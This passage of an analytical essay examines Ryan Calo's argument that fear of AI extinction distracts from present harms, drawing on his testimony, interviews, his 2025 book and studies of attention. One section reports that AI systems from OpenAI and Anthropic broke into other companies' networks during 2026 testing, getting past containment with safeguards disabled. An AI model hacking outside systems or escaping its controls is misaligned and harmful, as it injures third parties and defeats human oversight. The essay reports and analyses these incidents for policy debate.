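A week after the statement appeared, Calo and three University of Washington colleagues took part in a public discussion called "AI Anxiety", hosted by Humanities Washington and a brewery. Bray covered it for the *South Seattle Emerald*, a local news site, in *Experts From the University of Washington Say Fear Surrounding AI Technology Is Misplaced*. She quotes Calo as saying of extinction, "Yes, it could happen if we're not careful with this". He then said that AI was already causing harm and that people should ask what anyone was doing about it. He called the extinction talk "just a distraction, in a way".

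The only evidence for the concession is this one report, but Bray clearly attributes the quotation to Calo. She names him directly after it and introduces the argument as his in the sentence before. She could have misheard a word or cut a qualification, but there is little reason to think she confused him with another panellist, since the rest of the quotation makes the same argument he made in Undark.

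It is also compatible with what he had written, since a low risk is still a risk and he had allowed in 2017 that nobody could be certain. The new part is the condition that extinction could follow from carelessness. This implies that somebody has to take care, which is roughly what the signers were asking for. Calo also spoke of what AI might do "10 years from now or 100 years from now", a range that starts much sooner than his 2018 guess about killer robots. He was probably using round numbers for effect, not making a new forecast.

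He gave liability for driverless cars as an example of neglected legal work. He asked whether the manufacturer, the software developer, or the authority that allowed the car on the road is responsible when a driverless car hits a pedestrian, and said, "We don't have that framework."

### The Senate testimony of July 2024

Calo testified to the Senate Commerce Committee on 11 July 2024. His written statement, *Prepared Written Testimony and Statement for the Record* (Calo, 2024), sets out three ways AI makes the loss of privacy worse.

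AI creates a huge demand for personal data, which gives companies a reason to collect everything they can and keep it indefinitely. AI also lets them "derive the intimate from the available". Target reportedly worked out from shopping habits which customers were pregnant, and researchers diagnosed postpartum depression from parents' Twitter activity with 83 percent accuracy. Privacy laws that protect only sensitive data don't prevent this, because companies start with data that nobody considers sensitive. Finally, AI widens the gap in knowledge and power between a company and its customers. Uber once studied whether people would pay more for a ride when their phone battery was running out.

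Calo asked Congress for a federal privacy law that would limit what companies collect, treat sensitive inferences like sensitive data, and forbid some uses. He also wanted Congress to bring back the Office of Technology Assessment, whose experts had advised lawmakers on new technology for twenty years until Congress stopped funding it in the 1990s.

He doesn't mention extinction in the written text, but the hearing was about privacy, so the omission is weak evidence of his views. After the sentence "The future of AI is more concerning still", he discusses chatbots that imitate people, such as AI "therapists" that record intimate thoughts and companions that flirt with users to sell them a subscription.

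His spoken answers to the Senate Commerce Committee were similar. According to the transcript, he told the senators that a streaming service could charge him more for a film when it could tell he was flustered and trying to make dinner for his children. He compared privacy to milk, where shoppers choose the fat content but the law limits the arsenic. The closest he came to discussing a catastrophe was mentioning a fabricated image of a bombing at the Pentagon that briefly pushed down the stock market. Another witness, Amba Kak of the AI Now Institute, brought up "Terminator like scenarios", but only to say that her own worry had been spam.

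At the hearing, Senator Ted Cruz rejected the doomsday view without adopting Calo's priorities. He complained of "hysterical doomsday prophecies" behind the Biden administration's plans for AI, then attacked federal efforts against bias and discrimination in AI systems as "speech police". Bias is one of the present harms that Calo most wants the government to address.

Later that month Calo explained his priorities at more length in a podcast, *Ryan Calo on Protecting Privacy Amid Advances in AI* (Frazier, Calo and Patja, 2024). He ranked the privacy law only about third, behind measures such as restoring the assessment office and properly funding agencies that already had technical staff. He no longer wanted a separate agency for AI, though he had proposed a federal robotics commission more than a decade earlier. He also called the supposed race with China a "shibboleth" that people used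 to block regulation.

The assessment office is a better answer to biased experts than the argument from motive. If legislators can't tell whether an executive's warning is honest, they need their own staff to check it. Calo recommended the office for technology in general and didn't suggest that it assess forecasts of extinction, but it could.

In the same conversation, Calo said that when people asked early on what would happen to nuclear waste, the experts replied that they had split the atom and could surely deal with a little waste. In 2024, he said, the country still had no real plan. He meant this as a lesson about rules for the AI that existed then. It is at least as good an argument for what people worried about superintelligence have been asking for, which is to prepare early for a danger that has not yet arrived.

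### The 2025 book

Calo's book *Law and Technology: A Methodical Approach* came out in late 2025. Lavrenteva (2025), in *Book Review*, welcomed it as a systematic and teachable method for a field that had long lacked one. The method has four steps. A scholar defines the technology and what is new about it, works out how it affects everyone it touches, judges those effects by a stated idea of what is good, and then recommends something an actual institution has the power to do.

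Calo's main complaint is that people treat technology as inevitable. In an interview, *Ryan Calo Wants to Change the Relationship Between Law and Technology* (Hendrix, 2025), he said he starts by teaching his undergraduates about the Amish, who turn down a new device if it does not fit their values. He also described the Collingridge dilemma. Early on, nobody knows what a technology will do, so it seems wrong to interfere, and by the time anyone knows, it is entrenched and has lobbyists. He recommends dealing with this by imagining possible futures and planning for them.

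Superintelligence would be a natural subject for this method. A society can refuse to build a machine more capable than itself, just as it can refuse a gadget, and scenario planning can help people think about dangers that have no track record. Calo's 2017 objection that there is no known path to superintelligence is close to the early half of the dilemma. The book's approach is more useful than that objection because worried officials can use it before the path is known.

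He has applied the approach to AI agents, which are systems that pursue a goal through many steps with little supervision. In a book talk, Future Knowledge's *Law and Technology*, he said that makers of agents would have a case for being liable only when they were careless if they could show that reasonable care can be defined and that their agents do a lot of good. Otherwise, courts might hold them responsible for harm however careful they had been. This answer is more specific than the one he had in 2018 for the makers of his lethal hybrid car, though it still assumes that a court will be able to deal with the harm afterwards.

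### The interview of September 2026

In the summer of 2026 OpenAI and then Anthropic disclosed that their AI systems had broken into other companies during testing, as Michigan Public reported in *Why did OpenAI's and Anthropic's AI models hack other companies?* (2026). UW News asked five University of Washington researchers, including Calo, how alarming they found this, and published their answers on 16 September in *UW researchers respond to recent concerns over AI risk* (2026).

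Calo first questioned the companies' motives. "The timing makes me a little skeptical," he said. He wondered whether OpenAI was trying to match Anthropic by making its own systems sound just as scary. He also wondered whether Hugging Face, one of the victims, wanted to look relevant. The company hosts AI models, and Nvidia was about to buy it. He then added, "But yes — this sort of emergent behavior is concerning."

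Nathan Hamiel, a security expert quoted in Science News Explores' *Uh oh! AI agents broke free and went on a hacking spree*, shared Calo's suspicion and thought the companies could use the incident to draw attention to the power of their models. The public knew only what the companies had chosen to report. But Michigan Public traced Anthropic's break-ins to human error, and a company does not obviously gain by admitting that it carelessly hacked strangers. The timing of an announcement is not evidence of whether the break-ins happened, and Calo didn't deny that they had.

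Calo had long used "emergent behavior" as a legal term for cases like his hybrid car example, and he now applied it to systems that had escaped from a test. This brings his legal work closer to superintelligence, a subject he had kept separate from it.

His colleagues disagreed about what the incidents meant. Franziska Roesner, a computer security researcher, blamed complex systems that companies were running without standard safeguards or audits, and was not worried about a runaway AI. Noah Smith said the public had heard about the beast getting out of its cage but knew too little about the cage. Chirag Shah, who had sat beside Calo on the 2023 panel, partly agreed that the companies were creating a scare to distract people from other harms. But he also thought the security threat was real, could be more devastating, and might leave people no time to react to it or reverse it.

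In 2023 Calo saw no obvious path from a next-word predictor to an AI that could get around "our every effort to contain it". The 2026 systems, which descended from those word predictors, got past some of the barriers around them and into other people's networks. They did not get around every effort to contain them. Science News Explores reported that their makers had turned off certain safeguards, were not watching the agents closely, and could have shut them down at any time. Even so, part of the path Calo could not see is now fairly easy to describe.

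## Does worry about extinction crowd out present harms?

Calo's complaint about attention does not depend on anyone's motives, since even an honest warning takes up legislators' time. In his 2017 essay, he called opportunity cost, meaning what people give up by spending limited money or attention on something else, the strongest argument against worrying too much about killer machines. AI was already causing pressing problems, he wrote, and by spending "so much energy on a quixotic existential threat" society risked what the information scientist Solon Barocas called an "AI Policy Winter". The phrase plays on the "AI Winter" of the late 1980s, when funding for AI research dwindled.

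In 2023 Calo answered the objection that people can worry about both extinction and present harms. "In theory, we can," he wrote in Undark. "In practice, money and attention are finite", and raising speculative risks above concrete harms has "significant opportunity costs". He thought the extinction statement seemed to acknowledge this by using the word "priority". That reads a lot into one word, since the signers did not ask anyone to make biased software a lower priority.

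### The argument in steps

Written out in full, the distraction argument goes like this:

1. The money and attention available for AI policy are limited.
2. Existential risk takes a disproportionate share of them.
3. If existential risk took less, present harms would get the difference.
4. Present harms therefore get weaker policy than they otherwise would.

Extinction risk and present harms can both get more of a Senate committee's limited time if the committee spends more of its days on AI and fewer on something else, such as farm policy.

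Whether a share of attention is "disproportionate" depends on how big the danger is. A large share is reasonable if AI has a 5 percent chance of causing extinction, but almost any share is too much if the chance is negligible. So although Calo ranks opportunity cost above his forecast, his argument depends on the forecast.

The rest is an empirical question. It could be tested by measuring how much time and money existential risk gets, and at least estimating where they would otherwise have gone. Calo does neither. In 2017, his only citation for the distraction claim was the summary line of the *Nature* comment, though he wrote more cautiously that too much attention "has the potential to distract policymakers". By 2023 he wrote that prioritising extinction "distracts", without having added any data.

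In *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk*, Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues (2025) use critics' statements in the press to reconstruct a more elaborate version of the distraction argument. It holds that talk of extinction increases hype and investment, lets technology executives dominate the policy debate, lets companies steer discussion towards the future, and draws legislators' attention to systems that do not exist yet. The authors find little evidence for these links and judge the claims "largely unsupported", though they accept that some distraction is possible. One of them works at the Future of Life Institute, a campaign group. The authors rely heavily on a single earlier analysis for their view that present harms have kept their share of attention.

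### Before and after the spring of 2023

That analysis comes from Grunewald's *Attention on AI X-Risk Likely Hasn't Distracted from Current Harms from AI* (2023), which compares the months before and after that spring's warnings. Grunewald, who works in AI governance and admits to being closer to the people worried about extinction, complained that people on both sides were asserting an answer without looking for evidence.

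President Biden's executive order of October 2023 covered bias, fraud, privacy and lost jobs. Members of Congress from both parties introduced bills on deepfakes, workers' rights and interference in elections. But three of the four roundtables on risk at the British government's AI Safety Summit that November dealt with subjects related to existential risk, which Grunewald counts as some evidence of crowding out. This evidence is weak, because a meeting of governments will naturally favour dangers that cross borders.

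Google searches for well-known critics of present harms, and for their organisations, mostly held steady or rose. Grunewald also fitted a simple statistical model. When searches about existential risk rose by one standard deviation, a measure of their usual variation, searches for the Algorithmic Justice League rose by 0.3 standard deviations and searches about copyright fell by 0.3. Most other effects were too small to distinguish from zero. The model assumes that no unmeasured influence affects both kinds of search, which Grunewald concedes is probably false. The critics also seem to have gained Twitter followers faster than before.

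In 2021 the Ford Foundation gave the Algorithmic Justice League, which campaigns against biased software, $570,000 over five years. In August 2023 it gave the league $1.33 million over three years, nearly four times as much per year. Two months later the league's founder, Joy Buolamwini, warned that putting hypothetical harms first "shifts the flow of valuable resources and legislative attention". These grants show no sign of money moving away from her own organisation, but foundations can take months to decide on a grant, so August 2023 was early to look for a change.

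A bigger difficulty is that interest in almost everything to do with AI was rising after OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022. Present harms could have gained attention, but less than they would have without the talk of extinction. The analysis suggests that attention to present harms probably did not collapse suddenly in 2023, but it does not rule out a smaller or slower loss.

### Three experiments with headlines

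Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, avoided that difficulty by controlling what people read. The two political scientists ran three online experiments between February and June 2024, with 10,800 participants in all, most of them American. They cite Crawford and Calo's comment as an early statement of the worry they tested.

One group of participants read five headlines, with opening lines, about AI as a threat to humanity. A second group read about immediate harms, a third read about benefits, and a control group read nothing. The researchers had ChatGPT rewrite real headlines in the style of *The New York Times* so that differences in tone would not affect the answers. Depending on the experiment, participants then rated what AI could cause, how likely it was to happen within ten years and how serious it would be.

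The headlines about extinction raised people's belief in AI's capacity for catastrophe by about a quarter of a point on a five-point scale. They did not consistently lower concern about immediate harms. In the first experiment, belief in AI's capacity for immediate harm also rose, by 0.18 points.

Only one result favours Calo. In the second experiment, people who had read about extinction rated the impact of immediate harms 0.42 points lower on a ten-point scale. But Hoes and Gilardi registered 69 hypotheses across the three studies, and with that many, a few will look true by chance. After they corrected for this, the drop narrowly missed the usual threshold for statistical significance. The drop did not reappear in the third and largest experiment, where participants rated immediate harms as more likely than catastrophe.

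This is good evidence that a few alarming headlines do not make people stop caring about bias or lost jobs. It bears less on Calo's argument, which is mainly about policymakers and budgets. A participant can rate both dangers as very serious, but a committee with time for only one hearing has to choose between them. The participants also answered soon after reading, so the experiments can't show what years of such coverage would do. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026), an overview of research, likewise treats the result as evidence against distraction in individual minds, but leaves open the effect on institutional agendas, funding, expertise and regulators' attention.

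### The winter that Calo feared

Lawmaking about present harms grew from almost nothing after 2017, when it should have stalled if fear of extinction had brought on a policy winter. Calo's search had found no congressional hearing on AI before 2016, so Congress took up the subject soon after Bostrom and Musk had made superintelligence famous. The timing does not prove that the fear helped, but it is hard to reconcile with the idea that the fear crowded out everything else.

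The states did most of the legislating. Swoboda and colleagues recount that in 2024 California's governor, Gavin Newsom, signed several bills on deepfakes and other fake content and vetoed one on catastrophic risk from the largest models. In the autumn of 2025, Newsom signed a narrower law on those models and a law on companion chatbots. By June 2026, 22 states had their own privacy laws, according to *US Privacy Bill Clash Over AI and Data Protection* (IANS, 2026).

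Calo's fear looks better founded in Congress, although privacy bills had been failing there for years before the alarm about extinction in September 2026. In July 2022, four months before ChatGPT appeared, a House committee approved one by 53 votes to 2, but House leaders never brought it to a floor vote. Calo asked the Senate for a federal privacy law in 2024, and there still wasn't one in September 2026. Quinlan (2026), in *Federal privacy law highly unlikely in 2026*, reported that experts blamed the midterm elections and other congressional priorities. Those priorities might have included the alarm about extinction, but it was then less than three weeks old.

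The main dispute is over whether a national privacy law should override stronger state laws. In June 2026, critics of the Republicans' SECURE Data Act said it would weaken protections such as California's. Its supporters wanted a single national standard and, as Roll Call's *Consent questions raised at data privacy bill hearing* (2026) reported, presented the bill as an American alternative to European regulation. "We're competing with China to innovate," said Brett Guthrie, a House Republican. Calo had complained in 2024 that people used the race with China as an argument to block regulation, and that argument explains more of this deadlock than concern about superintelligence does.

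Events in 2025 allow a rough test of the reverse case, because existential risk received less attention from policymakers that year. In Paris that February, France hosted the successor to the British summit and called it the AI Action Summit. Vice-President J. D. Vance told the delegates that he had come to talk about AI opportunity, not AI safety.

President Trump revoked Biden's executive order on AI in January 2025, which removed its instructions on bias along with its testing requirements for the most powerful models. Work on present harms and work on extinction risk both lost out under an administration that wanted less regulation of AI. If fear of extinction had been holding back work on present harms, that work should have gained ground in Washington as the fear lost influence. One change of government is limited evidence, but it suggests that opposition to regulation hinders work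 on present harms more than fear of extinction does.

Existential risk became a concern in Washington again in September 2026, after Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic. *Congress gripped by AI panic after doomsday warnings* (Solender, 2026) reported that dozens of members of Congress called for urgent action. Representative Ted Lieu was promoting a bill to require developers to build in a "kill switch", and Senator Bernie Sanders was preparing one to pause advanced AI and ban superintelligence. *Bernie Sanders convenes a private Senate briefing on AI dangers* (Stan, 2026) reported that Sanders also arranged a private briefing for senators with the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton and others.

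None of the bills Solender described was about bias or privacy, as Calo would have predicted. But the article was about doomsday warnings and might not have mentioned other bills. The House's schedule had changed very little. It had four working days left before the election, and Speaker Mike Johnson was planning a vote on a narrow bill about data centres, whose energy use was on Calo's 2023 list of present harms. House Republican leaders gave no sign of wanting a wider AI law, so at that point the alarm had changed what members said more than what they voted on.

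### Rules that would serve both

Several writers have argued that the two causes need not compete. In *Reconciliation Between Factions Focused on Near-Term and Long-Term Artificial Intelligence*, Baum (2018) proposed reconciling "presentists" and "futurists" through their shared interest in AI. In *Bridging near- and long-term concerns about AI*, which lists Calo's essay among its references, Cave and ÓhÉigeartaigh (2019) called the divide a mistake. They argued that today's policies and collaborations could shape what happens much later, and that people working on present harms could use the other camp's forecasts. *Current and Near-Term AI as a Potential Existential Risk Factor* (2022) adds that harms from existing systems may make other existential risks worse, in which case reducing those harms would also help prevent extinction.

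Testing is the simplest example of a measure that addresses both present harms and the risk of extinction. An article in TIME noted that audits had already exposed bias in facial recognition and could one day catch a system subverting human control. In 2016 Calo demanded that somebody "sign off on this stuff", a requirement that would serve both purposes.

Incident reporting is another. A duty to report break-ins like those by OpenAI's and Anthropic's systems would help other potential victims protect their networks and give researchers a record to use in studying loss of control. Liability could help too, because it would give the maker of Calo's lethal hybrid car a reason to look for misspecified goals before selling it.

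People can support such rules for different reasons. *Bridging the gap* calls this an "incompletely theorized agreement", a legal term for agreeing on a rule without agreeing on why it is right.

But agreement is harder to keep once somebody has to draft the rule. Checking hiring software for bias and checking whether a model resists being switched off take different skills. The California bill that Governor Newsom vetoed in 2024 focused on the largest models, and he objected that smaller, specialised ones might be just as harmful. A bill like that would do little about the risk scores that courts use. Swoboda and colleagues give the example of removing biased and toxic material from training data, which may reduce present harms but, on some accounts of existential risk, would do nothing to reduce that risk.

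The labels "near-term" and "long-term" also make the two sides look further apart than they are. Prunkl and Whittlestone (2020), in *Beyond Near- and Long-Term*, cite Crawford and Calo for the view that long-term concerns are a distraction, and argue that the labels combine four separate questions: how advanced the AI is, how far off its effects are, how certain they are and how extreme. For example, software that affects privacy, Calo's favourite subject, is already in use, but its effects could last for generations if it permanently changes what people expect to keep to themselves. Prunkl and Whittlestone suspect that much of the division comes from a choice between working on well-understood problems and working on potentially extreme ones.

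### Where surveys do not look

The best defence of Calo concerns institutions. Officials, foundations and researchers decide what to work on, and a survey of the public does not measure which problems they pass over. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* cites Domínguez Hernández and colleagues, who argue that influential governance agendas can create a "visibility gap" around documented harms. The roundtables at the British summit may be an example.

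Expert time is especially hard to trace. A young computer scientist who studies loss of control might otherwise have studied biased lending, in which case Calo is right that the worry diverts effort from present harms. But no such effort is lost if the alternative was a job in advertising software. Neither Grunewald's analysis nor the experiments can show which is more common. Researchers could learn more by counting hearings, staff appointments and grants on each subject before and after a shock such as Coxon's warning.

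On the day Anthropic's shares began trading in November 2026, Emily Bender, a linguist at Calo's university, told a Seattle television station that the money flowing into AI could be used to influence officials and direct regulation towards hypothetical dangers (KIRO 7's *UW researcher warns AI hype masks real damage* (2026)). Lobbying records may eventually help to test this prediction.

A little direct evidence supports Calo's premise that expert time is limited. A senior House Democrat told Solender anonymously that "it would be a waste" to have staff learn about AI in depth when a proposed select committee could do that work for them. But the same member favoured setting up the committee, and Congress could also revive its technology assessment office, as Calo recommends. Either would give Congress more expert time for AI, so members would have less need to choose between dangers.
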